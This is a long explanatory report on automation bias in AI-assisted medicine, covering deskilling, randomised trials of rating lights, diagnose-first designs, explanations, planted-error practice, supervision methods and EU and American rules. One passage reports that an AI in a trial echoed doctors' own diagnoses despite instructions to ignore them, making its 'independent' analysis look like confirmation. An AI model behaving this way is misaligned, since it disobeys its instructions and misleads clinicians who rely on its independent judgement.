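Some doctors think this worry underestimates how medicine adapts. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled fearing that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer need to, because better technology lets them treat many complications without open surgery. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports the story from a conference in New York.

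Others apply the same reasoning to the curriculum. In an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), one contributor wants schools to identify "legacy competencies" that are no longer worth the time. Students have a great deal to learn, and practicing skills that AI has made unnecessary leaves them less time for everything else. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* recalls the 1960s fear that calculators would destroy children's mathematical skills, but calls the resemblance to AI superficial.

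Chehade's story is encouraging, but it leaves out the years in between, when some patients presumably still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen. Diagnostic reasoning also differs from a surgical technique, which a surgeon can replace with another. A doctor who has to catch an AI's mistakes still needs some of the skill that the AI makes seem unnecessary. AI also differs from a calculator, which almost never gets a sum wrong and so rarely needs checking.

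How much this matters depends on how accurate the AI is. If doctors' corrections came to do more harm than good, patients would be better off with doctors who deferred to the AI, and an inability to reason without it would matter mainly during outages. That is a risky assumption for students who will practise for 40 years, and it is riskier in some places than others. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez note that doctors in poor or rural areas can't count on electricity, an internet connection or access to AI. A student who trains with constant help from AI may be badly prepared to work there.

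Educators who accept that doctors still need these skills disagree about when students should start using AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting its use in patient care until trainees have basic clinical competence. Research on learning has also identified an "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or even disruptive once they have some expertise. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that Ke and colleagues used this effect to explain why never-skilling is mainly a danger during early training. But the effect could also justify introducing AI early and giving beginners plenty of help, provided that teachers withdraw the help as students improve, which ChatGPT doesn't do unless asked.

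### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would randomly assign new medical students to different ways of learning with AI and follow them into their first years as doctors. One group might use ChatGPT freely from the start, while another might have to write down their own reasoning before consulting it. A group with no AI would give the clearest contrast, but hardly any students would comply for years, so the researchers would need records of how students actually used AI.

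The researchers would test everyone at the start and then every year. Some tests would take place without AI, to detect never-skilling. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez suggest several, including oral exams and the Script Concordance Test, which compares how students and experienced doctors interpret uncertain information. Other tests would include AI advice, some of it right and some wrong, to measure automation bias. Both kinds are necessary because a student might reason well alone but accept whatever the AI suggests when tired, or reason badly and distrust the AI. Some of the advice should also come from a system the students have never used, to find out whether trust in ChatGPT extends to other AI.

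The study might need only about 440 students, whom a few large medical schools could recruit in a single year. This assumes that one group accepts 50% of wrong recommendations and the other 40%, that each student sees four wrong recommendations, and that a student's four answers are moderately similar to one another (a correlation of 0.2). About 154 students per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and starting with about 220 per group would allow for 30% dropping out over the years. The greater difficulty is that students would pick up each other's habits. If that halved the difference between the groups, the study would need about four times as many students.

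It would also take at least six or seven years, by which time students would be using very different models. Researchers could get a quicker answer by testing current medical students. Once they had the students' ChatGPT records and earlier exam results, they could compare heavy and light users who had started with similar marks. Such a study could not fully separate the effect of ChatGPT from the reasons some students use it more, but unlike the existing surveys, it could show whether heavy users go on to accept more wrong advice.

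## Do practice, prompts and changes to the software work better than instruction?

Practice, prompts and software changes might work better than instruction, but no published study seems to have compared them directly with a lesson on AI's limits. The most promising result comes from software that rates each of the AI's recommendations. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first has had mixed results, and hardly anyone has measured whether practice with planted errors protects clinicians from automation bias.

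### A rating for each recommendation

After finding that AI-trained doctors did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors, Qazi's group tried changing what the software displayed. It posted the results in a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The researchers gave 72 doctors six vignettes, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that they could choose to read. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the doctors had already had AI training, and the trial's registration required at least 10 hours.

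The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to see the recommendations either alone or with a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and a rating of each recommendation. The rating was shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the registration, it was the average confidence of three LLMs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model that made the recommendations.

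The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Doctors who saw these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders did not know which doctors had seen the additions.

The light gave the doctors new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong, so they could have made this gain just by distrusting the red ones, without getting better at judging the advice themselves. That might satisfy a hospital as long as the light works, but a medical school would also want to know whether doctors do better once the light is gone. Researchers could test this by switching it off for the last few cases.

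The trial's abstract reports only one average, which combines cases with right and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, doctors gained about 15 points on each (3 to 28). That would be roughly half the points doctors seem to have lost to planted errors in the group's earlier trial. But an orange or green light may also have encouraged doctors to accept right advice, in which case the gain on the altered cases was smaller than 15 points.

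The trial also can't separate the effects of the two additions. The light probably mattered more, because the accuracy figure resembles a general warning, and general warnings did little in the experiments with students.

A red light's usefulness depends on how often the AI is wrong. The table applies an invented rating system to two sets of 100 recommendations. The system gives a red light to 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

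| Per 100 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 40 | 8 |
| Red lights on right advice | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that a red light marks wrong advice | 89% | 47% |

In the first set, a doctor could reject every recommendation with a red light and rarely lose good advice. In the second, a doctor who did this would reject nine right recommendations to avoid eight wrong ones. A red light would still be a good reason to check a recommendation, though that takes time.

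The rating will sometimes be wrong. A red light on correct advice could lead a doctor to reject it, and a green light on wrong advice could stop a doctor from checking it. The second mistake is more likely if the three models share gaps in knowledge. The trial may also have made rating unusually easy. Because the researchers planted the errors, GPT-5.1 was rating some advice that it might never have given, and it could be less critical of its own mistakes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that it is still hard to calculate reliably how uncertain an LLM's answer is.

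Researchers could measure the harm from mistaken ratings by deliberately putting green lights on some wrong advice and red lights on some right advice. They would then need to report how often doctors followed right and wrong advice under each color of light.

### Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing the AI's diagnosis first may influence how a doctor interprets the whole case, an effect known as anchoring. One remedy is to make doctors commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means any design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The skin study by Xu and colleagues gave this remedy some support, because doctors deferred to the AI more when its diagnosis and explanation came first.

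In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing with an AI that gradually stopped working. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them, chosen at random, answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The others saw the suggestion first. The researchers told everyone that the AI had scored 96% in earlier tests. In the study, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

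Over all 40 recordings, people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion did about as well as people who saw it first. In the last ten, where every suggestion was wrong, those who answered first got 52% right and those who saw the suggestion first got 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for the gap, so chance could explain it, but there was no sign that answering first protected people.

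The group that answered first was about as accurate without help at the end as at the beginning. Their final answers to the last ten recordings were less accurate than their initial ones, so some people must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. An accuracy figure like the one in Qazi's trial could have the same effect, although Qazi and colleagues meant theirs as a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

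For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different one. They meant this as an extra clue that the system was faulty, but it may also have confused participants about the sounds themselves. On the first ten recordings, when the AI was working well, participants averaged only 81%, which is lower than they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

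A larger trial found that it made little difference overall whether doctors saw the AI's analysis before or after making their own diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The system analysed the case independently, then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who diagnosed first averaged 82%, a difference of 3 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 8). The second group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis.

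On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 9 points higher (1 to 16). Committing to a diagnosis may therefore have made doctors slower to accept good advice. This fits earlier research, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. However, Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, and their AI averaged 87% on its own, so doctors had much to gain from following it. The trial doesn't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

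Among the doctors who diagnosed first, the score for these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. They also had a second chance to think, so some of the improvement might have happened without the AI's advice.

In the same trial, the doctors who diagnosed first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI tended to repeat those answers, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of these cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation. Software could avoid the problem by generating the AI's answer before the doctor types anything and hiding it until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

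Even writing down their own answer first doesn't stop people from deferring to AI later. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology trainees read mammograms alone, then reassessed them with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. Others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, which was also the main reason trainees gave for changing only their confidence.

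### Questions that make people reflect

Software can also ask people to justify an answer before they finalise it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but took more effort. In Ren's experiment, asking undergraduates for their reasons also reduced overreliance, but the published figures were inconsistent. Asking doctors to consider how far they trusted an AI's list of diagnoses did not improve their accuracy.

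According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and training aimed only at biased thinking has had inconsistent results. This is a reason not to expect too much from reflection, since pausing won't help a doctor think of a disease they have never heard of.

Reflection could also lead people to reject correct advice, so a test has to count how often they accept it. Asking for reasons only in some cases would reduce both this risk and the extra work. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, for example, recommends a "diagnostic time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with what the doctor sees at the bedside. This recommendation is untested, and the time-out would miss errors when the doctor doesn't notice a conflict.

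### Explanations and richer displays

If an AI shows what it based its answer on, a doctor might notice when the basis is unsound. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients had respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Half saw only an AI's assessment, and the other half also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray it had used.

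A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without a heatmap and 4.4 points with one. Other models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not significantly offset the loss, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Jabbour's explanation was that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. A bright patch over a bone shows which area influenced the model, but the clinician still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age.

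LLMs can explain themselves in words, which are easier to understand, but a 2026 experiment suggests this may not solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications, or both.

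People who saw the fullest display followed right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. But they rejected wrong advice less often, 35.4% of the time compared with 43.8%. Their overall accuracy was still higher, at 66.9% compared with 61.8%, because most of the advice was right. They were only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, with a d′ of about 0.4 compared with 0.3. On these figures, the fullest display would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 47% of the time, mostly by getting people to agree with it more.

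Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was right, but people who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more. Seeing them disagree made no clear difference. This is worrying for ratings based on several LLMs, since doctors might treat a green light as proof that the advice is right. However, the participants were laypeople judging cars, and agreement between models can be informative if their errors differ.

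The format of an explanation can also affect automation bias. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

Software could instead make the AI's sources easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is hard to verify. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 laypeople decided whether to rely on an AI's fact-checks and could click to open the source documents. They rated the documents the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

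For doctors, the equivalent might be a link from each statement to the test result or guideline that supports it. But people can find a source useful without making fewer mistakes, and they often don't open sources at all. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened an LLM's sources only 22–28% of the time.

### Practice with planted errors

Practice would let students encounter an AI's mistakes before a patient is at risk. In the Berlin control-room experiments, seeing an aid fail reduced later errors of the same kind. Three proposals would adapt this training for medicine, but none has outcome data. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* describes a simulator in which students have to notice, investigate and correct deliberate faults in an AI system. *From authoring to editing* (2026) proposes that students hold a simulated consultation while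 an AI takes notes, then search the notes for invented facts, omissions and statements attributed to the wrong person. The article on sepsis recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 30-minute workshop for internal medicine trainees, which teachers added to an existing journal club. After a short talk, the trainees used an LLM, compared the answers they got and discussed them with a teacher. The comparison could show them that the same question can produce different advice. But the teacher can't be sure that a live LLM will make an instructive mistake, so planted errors are more dependable.

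Simply encountering errors is unlikely to be enough. Schlicker and colleagues' participants went through 40 recordings while the AI got steadily worse, without feedback on which answers were right. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Even the Spanish doctors who were immediately told each patient's outcome failed to discover that an AI's labels were useless. Vinas and colleagues think these doctors probably assumed someone had already validated the AI.

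In a debriefing, a teacher can point out the errors that students missed and ask what would have revealed them. Students also need to see why they were right to accept the correct advice. If half of the advice in every practice session is wrong, students may learn to expect the same error rate on a ward where the AI is right nine times in ten. A more realistic mix would contain fewer errors but need more cases.

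A fair test of such practice would use errors that the students had not practised on. For example, students who learn to spot invented drug interactions might still miss a misread blood test.

### Supervision and work without AI

Teachers can also use real patients' cases. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposed the DEFT-AI method for supervising trainees who consult an AI. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a presentation for clinical teachers, sets out the steps.

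Suppose a trainee asks a chatbot about a breathless patient and it suggests heart failure. The supervisor first asks what the trainee thought was wrong and what they typed into the chatbot (diagnosis). Next they discuss which findings support heart failure, which count against it, and whether the trainee read the chatbot's sources (evidence). The trainee then considers where their own reasoning differed from the chatbot's and which was right (feedback).

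The supervisor then teaches whatever was missing, such as how to read the chest X-ray or why the prompt should have included the patient's medicines (teaching). Finally, the supervisor advises the trainee on using AI safely in future (AI recommendation).

This method addresses a weakness of general courses by having the trainee check a particular answer about a particular patient. It also draws on the medical knowledge that helps people catch errors. However, the conversation usually starts after the trainee has seen the AI's answer, and they may no longer know which ideas they had before seeing it. The supervisor also has to know that the trainee used AI. According to Ochsner's presentation, if teachers never demonstrate AI use, trainees "do it badly — and privately".

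Teachers have begun to adopt DEFT-AI. The American allergy specialists' society, AAAAI (2026), recommends it in a handout as a way to counter automation bias and loss of skill, and UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* teaches it as a model for clinical supervisors. No published study seems to have tested whether trainees supervised in this way accept wrong AI advice less often. A teaching hospital could test this by introducing the method on some wards before others, then giving all its trainees the same mix of right and wrong advice.

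Medical schools and hospitals could also regularly set cases to be solved without AI. These would give students practice at reasoning for themselves and show teachers how well they do it. Students would also learn how accurate they are alone, which could help them decide when to overrule an AI. But such cases give no practice in handling wrong AI advice, and nobody seems to have tested whether they reduce automation bias.

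The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that working without AI is enough to protect skill, because its doctors still did many procedures without the software. Such work might be more useful if a teacher reviews what the doctor missed.

### How the measures compare

The table lists the best evidence for each measure, with its effect on right and wrong advice where the researchers reported them separately.

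| Measure | How it is supposed to work | Best evidence | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and coloured rating | Shows doctors which advice is likely to be wrong | Randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors | Score 7.6 points higher overall | No separate results for right and wrong advice; ratings can be mistaken |
| Own diagnosis first | Keeps the AI's answer from shaping the doctor's first impression | Randomised trials by Schlicker and colleagues (48 people) and Everett and colleagues (70 doctors) | No overall advantage in either trial; 52% right, against 65%, when all the advice was wrong | Doctors may be slower to accept good advice |
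| Questions about one's reasons | Makes people think before accepting advice | Ren's experiment with 342 undergraduates | 40% of wrong advice accepted, against 62% | Inconsistent figures; no medical students |
| Heatmap explanations | Show which parts of an image the AI used | Jabbour's 2023 experiment with 457 clinicians | No significant protection from a biased model | Clinicians must work out what the heatmap implies |
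| Richer displays | Show the assessments and reasons behind the advice | Experiment by Mishra and colleagues with 240 laypeople | 77% of right advice followed, against 68%; 35% of wrong advice rejected, against 44% | Used-car prices, not medicine |
| Practice with planted errors | Lets students learn from an AI's mistakes safely | Control-room experiments; only proposals in medicine | Fewer errors of the kind practised | May not carry over to other errors |
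| DEFT-AI | A supervisor questions the trainee's reasoning and use of AI | Proposal in a review article | Untested | Takes time, and the supervisor must know that the trainee used AI |
| Regular cases without AI | Keep independent reasoning in use | No direct test | Unknown | No practice in handling wrong advice |

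## What do medical schools and regulators ask for?

Regulators and accreditors increasingly ask for teaching about AI, but none of the main rules requires anyone to show that this teaching reduces automation bias. European Union law requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy, and American medical schools will have to teach the appropriate use of AI from July 2027. Official advice also covers software and working methods, though much of it isn't binding.

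### Training and oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act applies to organisations that develop AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers), such as hospitals. Article 4 originally required both to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

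The new wording was a compromise. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, wanted a purely voluntary model, while the European Parliament wanted a more prescriptive duty.

The duty covers chatbots as well as specialised software, and contractors as well as employees. A medical student who uses AI for a hospital during a placement may be covered too, but a student revising with ChatGPT at home probably isn't. Hospitals can choose any form of training and don't have to test or certify anyone. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that they keep records and regularly check whether the training has met its objectives. But if the objective is that staff can list an AI's weaknesses, a hospital could meet it without finding out whether staff accept wrong advice less often. The 20-hour course in Pakistan would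 almost certainly have been enough to comply.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

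These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay among the law's main changes. The Act's provisions on training hospital staff therefore apply well before its requirement that makers design diagnostic systems for effective oversight. Makers must already meet the EU's safety rules for medical devices, however.

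### How many medical schools teach AI?

Most American medical schools taught something about AI by 2023–24. The Association of American Medical Colleges surveyed 208 schools, nearly all in the United States, for *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025), and 182 replied. Of those, 140 (77%) taught AI, up from 88 of 166 (53%) a year earlier. Even if none of the 26 schools that didn't reply taught it, the share would be 67%.

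AI was in the required curriculum at 107 schools, or 59% of those that replied, up from 37% the year before. The most common required topics were basic concepts, at 60 schools, and social, ethical and legal questions, at 57. Only 41 schools reported required teaching on AI in patient care. The survey didn't list checking an AI's answers as a topic, so it can't show how many schools taught that. Only 30% of schools gave students secure access to an AI tool, and supervised practice would be harder to arrange at the other schools.

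These figures are nearly three years old, and the share is probably higher now. Teaching also varies a good deal between schools. AAMC's *Medical schools move from worrying about AI to teaching it* describes an elective at George Washington University and exercises at the University of Virginia in which students use AI to diagnose fictitious patients and plan their treatment.

From 1 July 2027, AI teaching will be an accreditation requirement for American schools that award the MD degree. *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), the standards of the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), requires education and practical experience in "understanding the appropriate use of artificial intelligence" in diagnosis and patient management. When LCME (2025) put a draft out for comment, it said the existing standards did not explicitly include AI. The draft called for education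 in the appropriate use of AI, and the final version added the word "understanding". That may make it slightly easier to comply through lectures, although students must still get some practical experience. The draft standards for the following year keep the same wording.

The requirement doesn't mention automation bias or specify how schools should test what students have learned. No medical school seems to make students pass a test of how they respond to wrong AI advice. The exercise by Hayden and colleagues came fairly close, because it recorded whether second-year students' diagnoses got better or worse after they used a chatbot, but it was a pilot. The final-year students at Imperial College also judged wrong answers from ChatGPT, but for a research survey.

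Existing accreditation rules could encourage schools to test whether students recognise wrong AI advice. The LCME requires schools to define what students should be able to do by graduation and to assess whether they can do it, partly through direct observation. A school that made this skill one of its objectives would therefore have to assess it.

If the test showed each student four wrong recommendations among some right ones, the school could use it to evaluate a course but would need more cases to decide who passes. A student who generally accepts half of all wrong advice would still reject at least three of the four about 31% of the time, by luck. For a class of 150, the school could estimate the average rate of accepting wrong advice to within about five percentage points.

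### What the AAMC recommends

The AAMC advises medical schools but doesn't accredit them by itself. Its *Develop Curricula Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* recommends that doctors, computer scientists, ethicists and students design AI teaching together, that the teaching cover the uses of AI in each specialty, and that institutions train the teachers. The AAMC says critical thinking is necessary "to avoid complacency and ensure vigilance" once AI becomes routine. The Berlin experiments give some reason for doubt, since students there grew careful about the kind of failure they had seen rather than about the aid in general.

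The AAMC has also produced a national framework, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, which sets out skills for using AI safely, from medical school to practice. It planned to develop the framework by reviewing the literature, having a working group draft the competencies, and gathering feedback through focus groups and a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions to reach agreement. This is a sensible way to decide what doctors should know, but it can't establish which teaching methods work. An earlier list of competencies that the AAMC hosts includes identifying automation bias and preserving skills.

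At the AAMC's annual meeting on 7 November 2026, two educators and an AI expert urged medical schools to quickly change what and how they teach, focusing on doctors' distinctively human skills. The speakers were Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, Marc Triola of New York University, and Karan Singhal, who leads health AI work at OpenAI (AAMC, *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care*, 2026).

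Wachter had given more specific advice in an earlier interview, published as AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*. He wants trainees to learn to write notes before they use software that writes them, and to list possible diagnoses themselves before an AI does. He would prefer AI tools that ask trainees for an answer and then criticise it. He suggests that practising doctors occasionally switch AI off. He also thinks students must remain expert in diagnosis "at least for now", even if they no longer need to memorise the Krebs cycle. This advice mostly concerns never-skilling and deskilling, and a doctor who keeps their clinical skills might still defer to an AI's persuasive wrong answer.

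### Guidance on software and working methods

American law gives software makers an incentive to let doctors check recommendations. It exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. In 2022 guidance on this rule, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that automation bias was more likely in urgent situations and when software gave a single answer instead of a list of options. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance to give makers more freedom to offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

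The FDA's concern about single answers is plausible, but in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses. That result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that regulators should test an answer format before treating it as a safeguard.

Another federal body, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), questions whether doctors can be relied on to catch AI's errors. In a brief on diagnostic safety, it says AI is turning clinicians from decision-makers into reviewers who act as the "final filter" for its output. This works only if people review consistently, which they often don't. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians effort, but that clinicians may have to check its output less carefully to get that saving. It also warns that a plausible suggestion can stop a clinician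 from considering less common diagnoses.

The most detailed British advice is *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, from Health Education England, which was then responsible for training NHS staff. It recommends that training help clinicians recognise their own biases. These include automation bias and the opposite problems, such as dismissing an AI with a good record or rejecting a recommendation only because it contradicts one's intuition. A course based on this advice would be less likely to teach only distrust. But the advice rests on interviews and existing literature, and it was last reviewed in April 2023, before most of the research on LLMs.

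Health Education England also reports a suggestion from the people it interviewed that clinicians record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, then record whether they changed it. Health Education England acknowledges that showing the AI's output late may lead clinicians to wrongly reject it. This fits Everett and colleagues' finding that doctors who diagnosed first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps.

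Such records would be useful even if the order made no difference. Once the correct diagnoses were known, a hospital could count how often the AI had led clinicians to abandon a right answer and how often it had led them to correct a wrong one. It could compare these counts before and after a training course, using its own patients and software.

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, applies its general professional standards to decisions made with AI. The World Health Organization addressed chatbots more directly in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, AI systems that can handle images and other data as well as text. It warned that health workers could overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or leave difficult choices to the AI. It made recommendations to governments, technology companies and health care providers.

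### How the demands compare with the evidence

| Demand | Who has to act | Closest evidence on automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (EU, Article 4) | Providers and deployers, now | Mixed results from short lessons for students and the public; no trial with untrained clinicians |
| Let overseers stay aware of automation bias (EU, Article 14) | Providers and deployers, from 2027 or 2028 | In a flight simulator, a lesson plus an order to check reduced commission errors but not omission errors |
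| Teach the appropriate use of AI (LCME) | American MD schools, from July 2027 | No known comparison of taught and untaught medical students facing clearly wrong advice |
| Let doctors review the basis for a recommendation (US law) | Makers who want to avoid device regulation | Explanations often increase acceptance of right and wrong advice alike |
| Record one's own opinion first (Health Education England, Wachter) | Nobody; advice only | No overall advantage in two randomised trials |

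Requiring training before trials have shown that it works can still be reasonable. Doctors need to know how to use a hospital's software, and a short course costs little compared with a serious diagnostic error. The greater risk is that a hospital treats a completed course as proof of safety and does less to improve the software or give doctors time to check its advice. Regulators could reduce that risk by asking hospitals for results from a test that includes both right and wrong AI advice, rather than for attendance records.

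### Who should bear responsibility?

Training requirements can also shift responsibility for an AI's errors from its makers and the hospitals that buy it to individual doctors. Makers largely determine how often a system is wrong and how easy its answers are to check. Hospitals choose the system and decide how many patients each doctor must see. But once doctors have taken a course, makers and hospitals can blame the doctor who missed an error. AHRQ notes that this doctor often has little insight into why the AI reached its conclusion.

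The usual answer is that doctors remain accountable for their patients and need the knowledge to do the job. The American Medical Association's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI that supports health care from the practice of medicine. The AMA also offers doctors case-based courses on evaluating and overseeing AI. A doctor may have information the AI lacks, such as that a patient has stopped taking a drug, and someone has to be able to explain the final decision to the patient.

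Both arguments have force, because a doctor can be accountable for a decision without being the only safeguard. The number of patients who get a wrong diagnosis because of an AI depends on how often it is wrong and how often doctors follow its errors:

patients misled = wrong recommendations × share that doctors follow

Suppose an AI is wrong in ten of 100 cases and doctors follow it in half of those, making five errors. Training that cuts that share by a third, as the lesson and order to check did in Skitka's flight simulator, would reduce the doctors' errors to about 3.3. If the maker halved the AI's errors instead and doctors stayed equally watchful, the doctors' errors would fall to 2.5. Doing both would reduce them to about 1.7. A rule that covers only training leaves out the AI's error rate, which doctors can't change.

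European law partly avoids the problem because Article 4 places the literacy duty on organisations rather than individual doctors. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It therefore advises organisations to document their training so they can prove they complied. Those records may protect a hospital in a dispute, but they don't show whether its doctors can catch an error.

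Records of doctors' decisions would help more. If many doctors at a hospital change correct diagnoses after seeing the same kind of wrong AI recommendation, the software or the way the hospital uses it is probably at fault, and retraining one doctor won't solve the problem. But a hospital could use these records against a doctor who overruled an AI that turned out to be right. Doctors who feared this might defer to the AI more often, which would make automation bias worse.
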